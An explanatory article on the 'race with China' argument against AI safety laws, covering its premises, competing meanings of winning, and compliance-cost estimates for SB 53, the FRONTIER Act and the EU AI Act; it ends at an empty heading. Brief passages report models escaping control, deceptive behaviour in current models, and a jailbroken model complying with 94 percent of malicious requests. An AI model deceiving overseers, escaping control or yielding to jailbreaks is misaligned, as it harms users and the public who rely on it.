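# The "Race with China" Argument in Domestic Debates over AI Safety Rules

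## The argument that safety rules would lose the AI race to China

The "race with China" argument is an objection to artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws. Politicians, companies and trade groups who make it say that such laws would slow their own country's developers but not Chinese ones, and that China would then take the lead in a technology of great economic and military value. It is one version of the competition argument, which is that legislators should reject, weaken or override a domestic AI rule because it would help a foreign rival get ahead.

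The argument is most prominent in the United States, but it also appears in Europe, and Beijing has a version in which the United States is the rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) dates its rise to the period since 2022. By early 2025 it had become official policy in Washington. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI on the grounds that it threatened American technological leadership, and Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

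### What frontier safety rules require

The disputed rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced systems. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

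A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, addresses the risks it finds, and protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also protects employees who report dangers. The risks in question are of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction,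 commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escapes control.

New York and Illinois have similar measures. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, all three states' frameworks cover transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and independent audits set the Illinois one apart. Audits are also central to the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need continuous assessment by a federally licensed verification body. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section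 Summary* (2026).

The term "safety rule" covers measures that differ greatly in how much they could delay a company. SB 53 requires a company to publish documents at or before a release, but it does not require the model to pass a test or the company to get a permit. A suspension order could stop a model altogether. An objection based on delay that applies to one of these measures may not apply to the other.

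### Who makes the rules

American states may regulate AI unless a valid federal law displaces their laws, which is called preemption. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the current proposal as the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards. A federal law can set a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place, or a ceiling, which displaces those as well. The FRONTIER Act has taken both forms within five months. As introduced, it was a ceiling that barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Trahan released an outline in November 2026 under which more protective state laws would survive. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026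 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

It is disputed whether anyone other than Congress can preempt state AI laws. After the Senate dropped a ten-year moratorium on such laws in July 2025, the president issued an executive order that cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), was more cautious but thought the administration's likely legal theories could meet significant obstacles in court.

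Because of this division of power, opponents can use the competition argument against a rule's content, whoever wrote the rule, or against the states' power to write rules at all.

### The four premises

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, gave perhaps the best short statement of the case when he announced a May 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He also said that growth in AI would strengthen national security, create jobs and stimulate the economy. On the day of the hearing, a U.S. Chamber of Commerce spokesman compared AI to the internet in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025),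 arguing that the internet had spurred growth because government had left it free.

Cruz's sentence is compact, and a good deal of the reasoning is implicit. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. **The prize premise.** Being ahead of the rival in AI matters greatly.
2. **The drag premise.** The proposed rule would slow domestic developers appreciably.
3. **The erosion premise.** This slowdown would cost the country its lead, because the rival would not be slowed as well.
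4. **The balance premise.** Losing the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

The conclusion is that legislators should reject, weaken or override the rule. Cruz asserts that winning the race matters and implies that rules slow American companies. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, was more open about the premise that this slowdown erodes the American lead over China. In a January 2025 post that Abiri cites, he complained that the previous administration had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and answered, "Obviously not." Neither Cruz nor Sacks weighs the harm that a rule might prevent.

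A rough formula shows how the parts fit together. Let *d* be the months of delay that a rule causes, *s* the share of that delay which the rival escapes, *v* the harm from each month of lead lost, and *h* the harm that the rule prevents. The argument succeeds if

*d* × *s* × *v* > *h*.

If any factor on the left is close to zero, the whole product is too, and if *h* is large enough, the argument fails even when the other three are substantial. The formula is too simple in giving every month the same value. On some views of AI, the lead hardly matters until a certain threshold, after which everything depends on it.

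Whether someone accepts the prize premise depends on those views. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, while noting that many experts hedge between them. The "dominance" camp holds the strongest form of the prize premise. It expects AI to eventually do AI research itself, so that even a small lead grows until its owner can disarm every opponent with little loss to itself. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power. In its view, coming second means losing income and influence, which matters, but losing a month is no catastrophe. The "extinction" camp expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI whoever builds it, and so sees no prize for building it first.

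The argument fails if safety rules don't slow developers down, even if the US lead over China is valuable. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that only requires what a company already does would not delay its releases or give China an advantage.

The erosion premise can be false even when the delay is real. The rival may face delays of its own, from its regulators or from a shortage of chips. A rival that trains its models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation, also has less to copy when the leader slows down. Or the lead may be long enough that the delay makes little difference, for example if the delay is two weeks and the lead is eight months.

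Someone who grants opponents of a rule all of this can still support the rule by denying the balance premise. A rule that averts a disaster may be worth a lost lead. Some rules may even protect the lead. Stolen model weights would give a rival the finished product, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they guard against such theft. Proponents of the argument seldom address a tension between the prize and balance premises. The more powerful someone expects AI to become, the more a lead is worth (*v*), but the damage an accident or a theft could do (*h*) tends to rise too.

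### Variants

Several arguments pass under the same name and rest on the premises in different ways.

The patchwork variant is the complaint that having to satisfy many differing laws at once slows companies down. President Trump, quoted in Washington Legal Foundation (2026), called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes. A single federal law would fully resolve this complaint even if it were strict, which is why Rep. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, could promise an end to the patchwork in a bill that also imposes audits.

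Another version of the argument is that safety rules will drive companies away. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance became too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A developer that moves from California to Texas does not change the American lead over China, so the warning supports the race argument only if departures strengthen China.

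The unilateral restraint objection concerns proposals to slow AI development itself. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. Nobody disputes the drag premise here, since these proposals are meant to cause delay, so the objection depends mainly on the erosion and balance premises.

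In countries that trail both the United States and China, the argument is instead that safety rules will deter investment and leave them further behind. Abiri reports that this worry contributed to the British government's delay of a comprehensive AI bill.

Some supporters of regulation agree that AI leadership is a prize worth winning but contend that safety rules help a country win it, by making buyers trust its products or by making its models harder to steal. Abiri finds this view among congressional Democrats, who have argued that well-designed guardrails can promote American leadership.

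### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the doctrine that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction of risk through near-term oversight, so states should win first and regulate later. When each power reasons this way about the other, the result is the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title. Abiri asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its advocates promise, rather than whether "race" is a good metaphor. He argues that the promise depends on three assumptions.

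The durable lead assumption is that a burst of unregulated speed can produce a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. Abiri thinks the evidence is against it, because the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a public ranking of chatbots fell from 9.3 to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. Of the four premises, this bears mostly on the prize, since a lead that disappears in months is worth less than one that lasts. But it damages the argument less than he suggests, because proponents only need to believe that falling behind at a critical moment would be dangerous, and the closer the rival is, the smaller the delay that would let it pass. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

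Abiri uses the confusing name "low drag assumption" for the belief that rules impose costs or delays large enough to matter and that removing them would bring a real gain in speed. This corresponds to the drag premise. He replies with cases from finance, car emissions and drug approval in which, on his reading, clear rules encouraged investment or shortened waiting times. He allows that badly designed rules do harm, and most of his cases come from outside AI. Under the same heading, he points out that China regulates its developers too, but that is evidence about erosion, a premise his scheme does not separate out.

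Abiri's net strategic benefit assumption, or net security benefit, is that reaching the frontier first brings security gains that outweigh the vulnerabilities created by hasty deployment. It combines the balance premise with the military part of the prize. Abiri responds to two of the better defences of this assumption. The first is that democracies must build the most advanced AI before authoritarian states can use it to impose their values. He answers that models leak and spread, so the first to build one may not keep control of it. The second is that safety researchers need the newest models to study. He answers that researchers with full access still struggle with deceptive behaviour in current models, and that staged release and compulsory testing still allow research.

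Abiri attacks an extreme doctrine, that "every month" outweighs "any" reduction of risk. An opponent of a particular bill does not have to believe this. They can accept most of Abiri's article and still maintain that a specific audit requirement or suspension power does more harm than good, so the premises have to be tested separately for each rule.

Abiri also distinguishes whether the argument is sound from whether the people who use it profit by it, two questions that people often confuse in public debate. He believes that technology companies amplify fear of China to avoid oversight, but that self-interest cannot explain why officials who sincerely care about security also accept the argument. He thinks these officials accept it partly because people commonly see one side's gain as the other's loss. Neither explanation bears on whether the premises are true, because companies that would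 save money if a bill failed and officials with no stake in it can each be right or wrong about whether it would help China.

An advocate's interest in the outcome does matter when the advocate also supplies the evidence. Much of the evidence on the burden of compliance comes from the companies that bear it and their trade groups. Schruers's association, for instance, has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that this estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

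## What it would mean to win the AI race

Politicians who warn that a safety rule would help China win the AI race rarely say what winning would mean. Quartz reported that President Trump called for one federal standard, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race". At Davos in January 2026, David Sacks worried that 1,200 different state laws could cause the United States to lose the race, according to Fortune (2026). Catching up could mean building a model as good as the best American one, taking America's customers or fielding better weapons. The prize premise, that being ahead matters greatly, may be true of weapons and false of customers, or the reverse. A safety rule can also bring a country closer to one of these goals while setting it back on another.

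### The Action Plan's account of dominance

The Trump administration gave its fullest answer in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the slogan "Winning the Race". In the introduction, Sacks and two other officials argue that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compare the contest to the space race. Two pages later, the plan sets a different goal, that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and lead in applying them. The officials also want allies to build on American technology.

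They never define an ecosystem or say what share of the world would count as dominance. Perhaps they saw no need to, since the goals often go together. The best model attracts customers, whose money helps pay for the next model. But the most capable models are not always the most used. In July 2026 Chinese models held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of AI systems. All five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) attributed the shift largely to price, because most corporate work does not need the smartest model.

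### Seven meanings of winning

**Winning can mean having the most capable model.** In its policy essay *2028* (2026), Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts (model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience), calls intelligence the most important, and hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, used the same measure in its *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). He concluded that the American lead was holding because the new Chinese model trailed by roughly seven months. Researchers measure such a lead by giving both countries' models the same tests and counting the months until the follower matches the leader. The result varies with the test. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, came first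 on a leaderboard for front-end coding but third on a broader index of intelligence.

In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, says he thinks Americans tend to see winning as reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. He describes AGI as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power. He doubts that anyone could measure such a victory, because it might not be obvious when someone had reached AGI. He also asks what the winner would do with a head start of perhaps six months that would put it in a categorically different position.

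**The fastest spread through the economy.** McGuire's colleague Michael Horowitz, discussing the same DeepSeek release, called the model gap "the wrong question". In his view, national power comes from good-enough systems that organisations adopt quickly and widely. Company surveys can measure adoption, and counts of machines offer a cruder measure. Froman reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 34,000. But a robot is not necessarily an AI system, and some of the other Chinese figures he cites are government targets, such as AI in 70 percent of key sectors by 2027.

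**The largest share of the world market** was Sacks's definition of winning in July 2025. He told an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies had, say, 80 percent of the market in five years, "it means we won", and that if Huawei had it, something had gone very wrong. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) reported the remarks. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed that "the metric is market share". He suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, though Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted how hard it would be to count them in China. Share by tokens can also differ from share by revenue, because a cheap model can process far more text than an expensive one and still earn less. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said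 America wins by "winning developers worldwide", as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO warns 'China is going to win the AI race'* (2025).

**Military advantage.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that drones also need minerals, factories and trained units. The Action Plan orders regular comparisons of how far American, rival and adversary security services have adopted AI tools, but adoption is a poor measure of strength. Bauschard thinks it is better to look for a specific gap in capability, such as one side being able to launch a cyberattack that the other can neither detect nor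 recover from.

Winning could mean **setting the world's standards**. The White House expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set them, while Anthropic expects the political systems where the most advanced AI is developed to do so. One could count the countries that copy each side's laws, or the technical specifications that manufacturers follow. These measures can give different results, because a country with no safety rules has none for others to copy, but its chips and software may still become the ones that everyone builds on.

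**Keeping powerful AI under control.** Law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson want American leadership to mean AI that is safer and more reliable as well as more capable. They compare building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe to racing towards a brick wall. Bauschard asks why Americans assume they would still control an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength. If neither country could control such an AI, both could lose. Measurement of this kind of control is at an early stage. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common technique for getting around safeguards, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The test shows how easily people can misuse a model, not whether its developer could control a much more capable one.

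Each company's definition of winning fits what it sells, though either definition may still be right. Nvidia, which sells chips to developers everywhere, defines winning in terms of developers. Anthropic, which sells frontier models, puts model intelligence first.

### Whether the race has an end

The space race had an obvious finish, the Moon landing, but it is hard to find people in the AI industry who will defend comparing the AI race to it. Anthropic writes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Huang called the contest a "long-term, infinite race", according to Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) went further and called the race "a convenient fiction", on the grounds that both countries will have advanced AI whatever happens.

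If the AI race has a finish line, the premise that winning brings a prize requires that the first country to cross some threshold gains a lasting advantage, that it gains this advantage before its rival also crosses, and that it is able and willing to use it. If all of this is true, a delay of a few weeks could decide the race, and a legislator would be right to worry about even a light safety rule.

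The most plausible threshold is the point at which AI systems can improve themselves. Arbel and Tokson consider this the best case for a durable lead but doubt it would produce one. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual bottlenecks, so a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. Still, a few months of explosive growth might be enough to win if the leader could use that time to disable the rival's weapons or research. That kind of winning, as Arbel and Tokson point out, would mean permanently disabling or subjugating another nuclear power, and politicians who have that aim should say so.

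If the race is a lasting competition, the premise depends on an estimate of the lead. Bauschard asks the right questions: which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and how long it would last. A two-week delay loses about two weeks of the lead's value, and the country can keep competing afterwards. Arbel and Tokson accept that such a lead is worth having, but they deny that it justifies skipping the cost-benefit analysis that governments do for drugs, cars and power plants.

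Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI leads erode as knowledge spreads to competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. This is good evidence that no single advance stays exclusive for long, but weaker evidence that a lead is worthless, because a leader that keeps producing advances can stay the same distance ahead even as competitors copy each one. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where copying a design is of little use without the factories and know-how.

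Anthropic's position falls between these two views. The company doesn't think the race has a finish line, but it thinks 2026 may come to look like a "breakaway opportunity", because AI increasingly helps to build its successors and an early advantage in computing power compounds. If so, losing a month now would matter more than losing a month in 2030. Someone who thinks the race has no end can therefore oppose delay almost as strongly as someone who thinks it has one.

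### Two policies, seven results

Suppose a law required every frontier developer to undergo an outside safety audit twice a year, instead of once a year as under the FRONTIER Act, and let developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Compare this with selling advanced chips to China. In December 2025, Trump (2025) announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent payment to the United States. The table shows how each policy would probably affect the race under each definition of winning.

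| Meaning of winning | Twice-yearly safety audit | Selling advanced chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable model | Slight loss, if it takes up researchers' time | Loss: Chinese developers can train better models |
| AGI first | Loss only if it delays the decisive step | Loss |
| Fastest adoption | Win if audits make buyers trust AI | Loss: Chinese firms can run more AI |
| Largest market share | Win or loss, depending on what buyers value | Win for chips, possible loss for models |
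| Military advantage | Win if auditors find security holes | Loss if the chips reach the army |
| World standards | Win if other countries copy the audit | Win if Chinese developers keep building on American chips |
| Control of powerful AI | Win if auditors can spot the danger | Loss if Chinese developers take fewer precautions |

The Action Plan supports the entry on audits and adoption. It blames slow adoption partly on distrust of AI and a lack of clear governance and risk standards, and partly on complex regulation. An audit could reduce the distrust if buyers believed in it, but would add to the complexity if it only produced paperwork.

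People who want the same kind of victory still disagree about chip sales. Krishnan argues that selling chips to China deprives Huawei of revenue and so slows its progress. Huang says that America can stay ahead only if it keeps China's developers, as TechRepublic's *Nvidia CEO* (2025) reported. Amodei answers that the sales defeat their own purpose, since better chips make better Chinese models, which compete with American ones for customers. The question is easier for anyone who judges the race by who has the better models. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

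Trump announced the chip sales to China on the same day that he promised an order against state AI laws. In a post quoted in EWN's *Trump says to sign order blocking AI regulation by states* (2025), he wrote that America could keep its lead in AI only under "One Rulebook". The columnist Dave Lee (2025) argued in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* that China was a "useful bogeyman" until technology companies wanted to sell to it. His charge of inconsistency is not entirely fair, because one rulebook and more chip exports can serve the same goal if winning means market share.

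If winning means having the best model, though, the two decisions are hard to reconcile. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, and compares this with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough, but chip sales directly reduce that advantage. Anyone who opposes audits because they would narrow the gap between models has a stronger reason to oppose the sales. Someone who defends the sales as a way to gain market share can still oppose audits, but needs evidence that audits would drive customers away from American companies.

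### A change of definition in mid-argument

Sacks's response to Kimi K3 shows how easily a speaker can move from one meaning of winning to another. By July 2026 he was no longer AI czar and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers. His post, as reported in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), began with capability, saying that a Chinese model had taken the top spot on a coding leaderboard for the first time and was scoring near the frontier elsewhere. He blamed bans on new data centres and the push for federal approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". He ended by writing, "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet."

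The leaderboard is evidence only about models. The remark about rules could mean that other countries will not adopt American standards, or only that they will not slow down when America does. America won the internet, to the extent that it did, because its companies gained the users and the revenue, not because it topped a benchmark. A year earlier, Sacks had defined winning as holding 80 percent of the market in five years, and one month's coding scores could not show that America was losing by that standard.

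Sacks could argue that a Chinese lead in model quality might in time become a lead in customers. Anthropic, which he opposes on regulation, also believes that better models drive sales. But this claim needs its own argument, and the evidence from the same month is mixed. Axios listed regulatory uncertainty among the reasons for businesses' growing interest in open-weight models, which supports Sacks, but it also listed cost and the wish for more control over the model. Dropping a federal approval process would not make American models cheap enough to compete or persuade their developers to release the weights.

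## How much safety rules cost AI developers in money and time

Whether a safety rule slows developers appreciably, as the drag premise holds, depends on how much money and time it takes. A rule can burden developers in four ways: they hire staff and write documents, test their models or pay outsiders to audit them, release models later, and give up projects that the rule has made unattractive.

Salaries and audit fees are fairly easy to estimate in advance and to check against a company's books afterwards. Delay is harder to measure because it requires estimating when the model would have come out without the rule. Abandoned projects leave almost no trace, so economists have to infer them by comparing firms or countries that face the rule with others that don't. The best-known estimates for AI rules cover only staff, paperwork and testing. They are given in euros and working hours, so they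 don't tell either side how many months a rule would add to development, which is what the race argument is about.

### The 17 percent figure for the EU AI Act

The most quoted estimate in this debate is that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, raises the cost of AI by up to 17 percent. It comes from a study for the European Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They listed the tasks that each of five proposed requirements would involve, priced the working time with standard tables from Germany's statistical office, and checked the results with experts and companies in workshops. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, compliance came to €29,277, or 17 percent. The largest item was €10,733 for making the system robust and accurate.

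Renda and colleagues expected the real figure to be about 36 percent lower by 2025, because companies would do some of this work anyway and would get better at the rest. That leaves roughly €18,700, or 11 percent of the development cost. This estimate excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants, as well as certification, which they counted separately at another €16,800 to €23,000 per product.

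Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He also warned that the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent and cost a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system up to €400,000. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably multiplied its 17 percent figure by all AI investment in Europe. The law's main duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as software that decides school admissions, and the study had assumed that these made up 10 percent of systems. Even for those systems, the full 17 percent applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

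The €400,000 figure has a similar history. CEPS suspected that Mueller had reached it by adding €71,400 for a year's maintenance to €330,000, CEPS's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for keeping its products up to standard). According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff argued that including the setup cost would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. This is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) still repeats both the €400,000 and the 17 percent as upper limits, and correctly applies the 17 percent only to the projects that the law affects.

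These estimates are of little use for judging frontier developers' costs. The study looked at a product that cost €170,000 to build, and many compliance tasks, such as writing documentation, do not cost a thousand times more for a product that does.

### Estimates for frontier models

The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated compliance costs in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It priced the toughest version then under negotiation, a European Parliament draft article that required outside evaluation of general-purpose models. The estimate assumed San Francisco salaries and allowed for a model failing its first outside evaluation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, it included about €644,000 for extra internal testing, €410,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was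 0.07 percent of an investment of almost €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth as many operations, the share was 1.34 percent.

These are rough estimates, as The Future Society acknowledged, and the final Act differs from the draft. The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. If only a tenth of the investment were counted toward the model, compliance would cost 0.7 percent instead of 0.07 percent, which is still small.

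More importantly, The Future Society assumed that a team of five would need over five months for the extra internal testing of the largest model. Its cost estimate includes their salaries but not any delay to the model's release. There may be no delay if the team can work while the model is still in training, but having to wait for the finished model would delay the release by several months, a serious loss in a close race.

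Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with a rule (*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, 2025). One California rule, which is not a frontier safety rule, requires businesses to assess the privacy risks of handling personal data. Claude and Grok estimated that this would take 400 to 580 hours in the first year, compared with an official estimate of 120. ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official figure.

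He also had the models estimate the burden of a proposed federal rule that does concern frontier developers, who would have reported to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours per company, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the burden, but for this rule two of the three estimates were close to the official one. Trade groups did tell the department that its figure was much too low.

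The models estimated that complying with New York's RAISE Act, as it stood six months before the governor signed it, would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart (2025) reports these estimates in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* and takes their wide range as a sign that the effects of such laws are hard to predict, but it may equally be a sign that the method is unreliable. Language models' estimates are not based on direct observation of compliance departments, and models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake. Official estimates are often poor too. Rinehart cites a federal review of 200 of them that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

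The highest estimate for the RAISE Act is 2,810 hours. At $250 an hour, the top of one model's assumed range for senior legal and technical staff, that work would cost about $700,000. This is 0.14 percent of $500 million in company revenue.

### Why the enacted laws ask for little new work

An estimate of a rule's cost should exclude work the company would have done anyway. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and with voluntary commitments by industry. All of them ask developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce their models' risks. Twenty AI companies signed one of the voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic drafted another as a template for legislators. A law that repeats such commitments still adds a burden, because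 a company loses the freedom to revise them.

CSIS found that the bills that became law were modest ones that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding proposals failed. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the annual outside audits, pre-training safety procedures or full shutdown capability that its vetoed predecessor would have required. New York's RAISE Act also lost its outside evaluation requirement after fierce opposition, but such a requirement survived in Illinois. The low cost of California's and New York's laws therefore doesn't show that an audit law would cost as little.

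A dedicated regulator would add to the cost. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly from new fees, assessments and penalties. The office said it was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment plans in response.

### Payroll and delay in a worked example

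A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how the burden of these costs varies with company size. Suppose a safety law requires 20 compliance staff at $400,000 each, or $8 million a year. Suppose also that a new model will raise the company's revenue by 10 percent as soon as it comes out, and that every week of delay costs one week of that extra revenue.

| | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $65 billion |
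|---|---|---|
| Compliance payroll as a share of revenue | 1.6% | about 0.01% |
| Extra revenue lost per week of delay | about $1 million | $125 million |
| Delay that costs as much as a year's payroll | about 8 weeks | about 11 hours |

If the law delays a release by even one day, the larger company loses more money than it spends on all its compliance staff. For the smaller company, the delay would cost more than the staff only after almost two months. The actual losses could be smaller or larger than calculated, because some customers will buy later and others will switch to a competitor and stay there.

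If a rule makes one American developer wait two weeks and its customers go to another American developer, the first company loses business, but the country's lead over China may not change. The harm to the country depends on whether the rule delays the best American models, and for how long.

A safety rule can take up a developer's computing power even if it doesn't affect a release date. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computers between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. If the developer does extra safety work on computers that would have served customers, the customers get less but every new capability arrives on time. If it takes the computers from research instead, better models arrive later, and customers also wait longer for the computers that become free when research is finished.

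The size of the delay depends on how strongly research responds to computing power. In Gan's model, the pace of research is proportional to

(*x* × *K*)^½,

where *K* is the developer's total computing power and *x* the share that goes to research. Halving that share therefore slows research by about 29 percent, not 50. In his baseline scenario, half of all computing power goes to research and 5 percent to safety, total computing power doubles every six months, and research reaches its endpoint after 18 months. Now double the safety share to 10 percent entirely at the expense of research. The pace drops by about 5 percent, and working through the equation gives a delay of about 18 days at the end of the period.

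The eighteen-day delay for twice as much safety work looks small, but it depends on the model's assumed square root and growth rates. The useful part of the model is the distinction between the two sources. A rule that makes a developer spend money on safety need not slow its research, so even an expensive rule may do little to help China.

Requiring approval before release is the most direct way for a rule to cause delay. The median American review of a new drug, for example, took 26.6 months before a 1992 law introduced fees to pay for reviewers, and about 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022, according to a study that Abiri cites. He takes this as evidence that fixed timetables and enough staff can make regulation faster. But a ten-month wait for approval would still set a frontier developer back by more than some estimates of the whole American lead. Drug reviewers can also rely on clinical trials,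 while there is no equally settled way to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

Companies can also lose time waiting for technical standards. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimated that an organisation realistically needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard. European standards bodies were planning about 35 standards for the AI Act, most of them due only months before August 2026, when the Act's duties for high-risk uses were then supposed to apply. Companies can work on several standards at once, so the total time would be less than the sum of the individual times. These standards are for high-risk uses, so they would be more likely to delay a hiring tool or a medical device than the model underneath it.

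### What other regulation suggests

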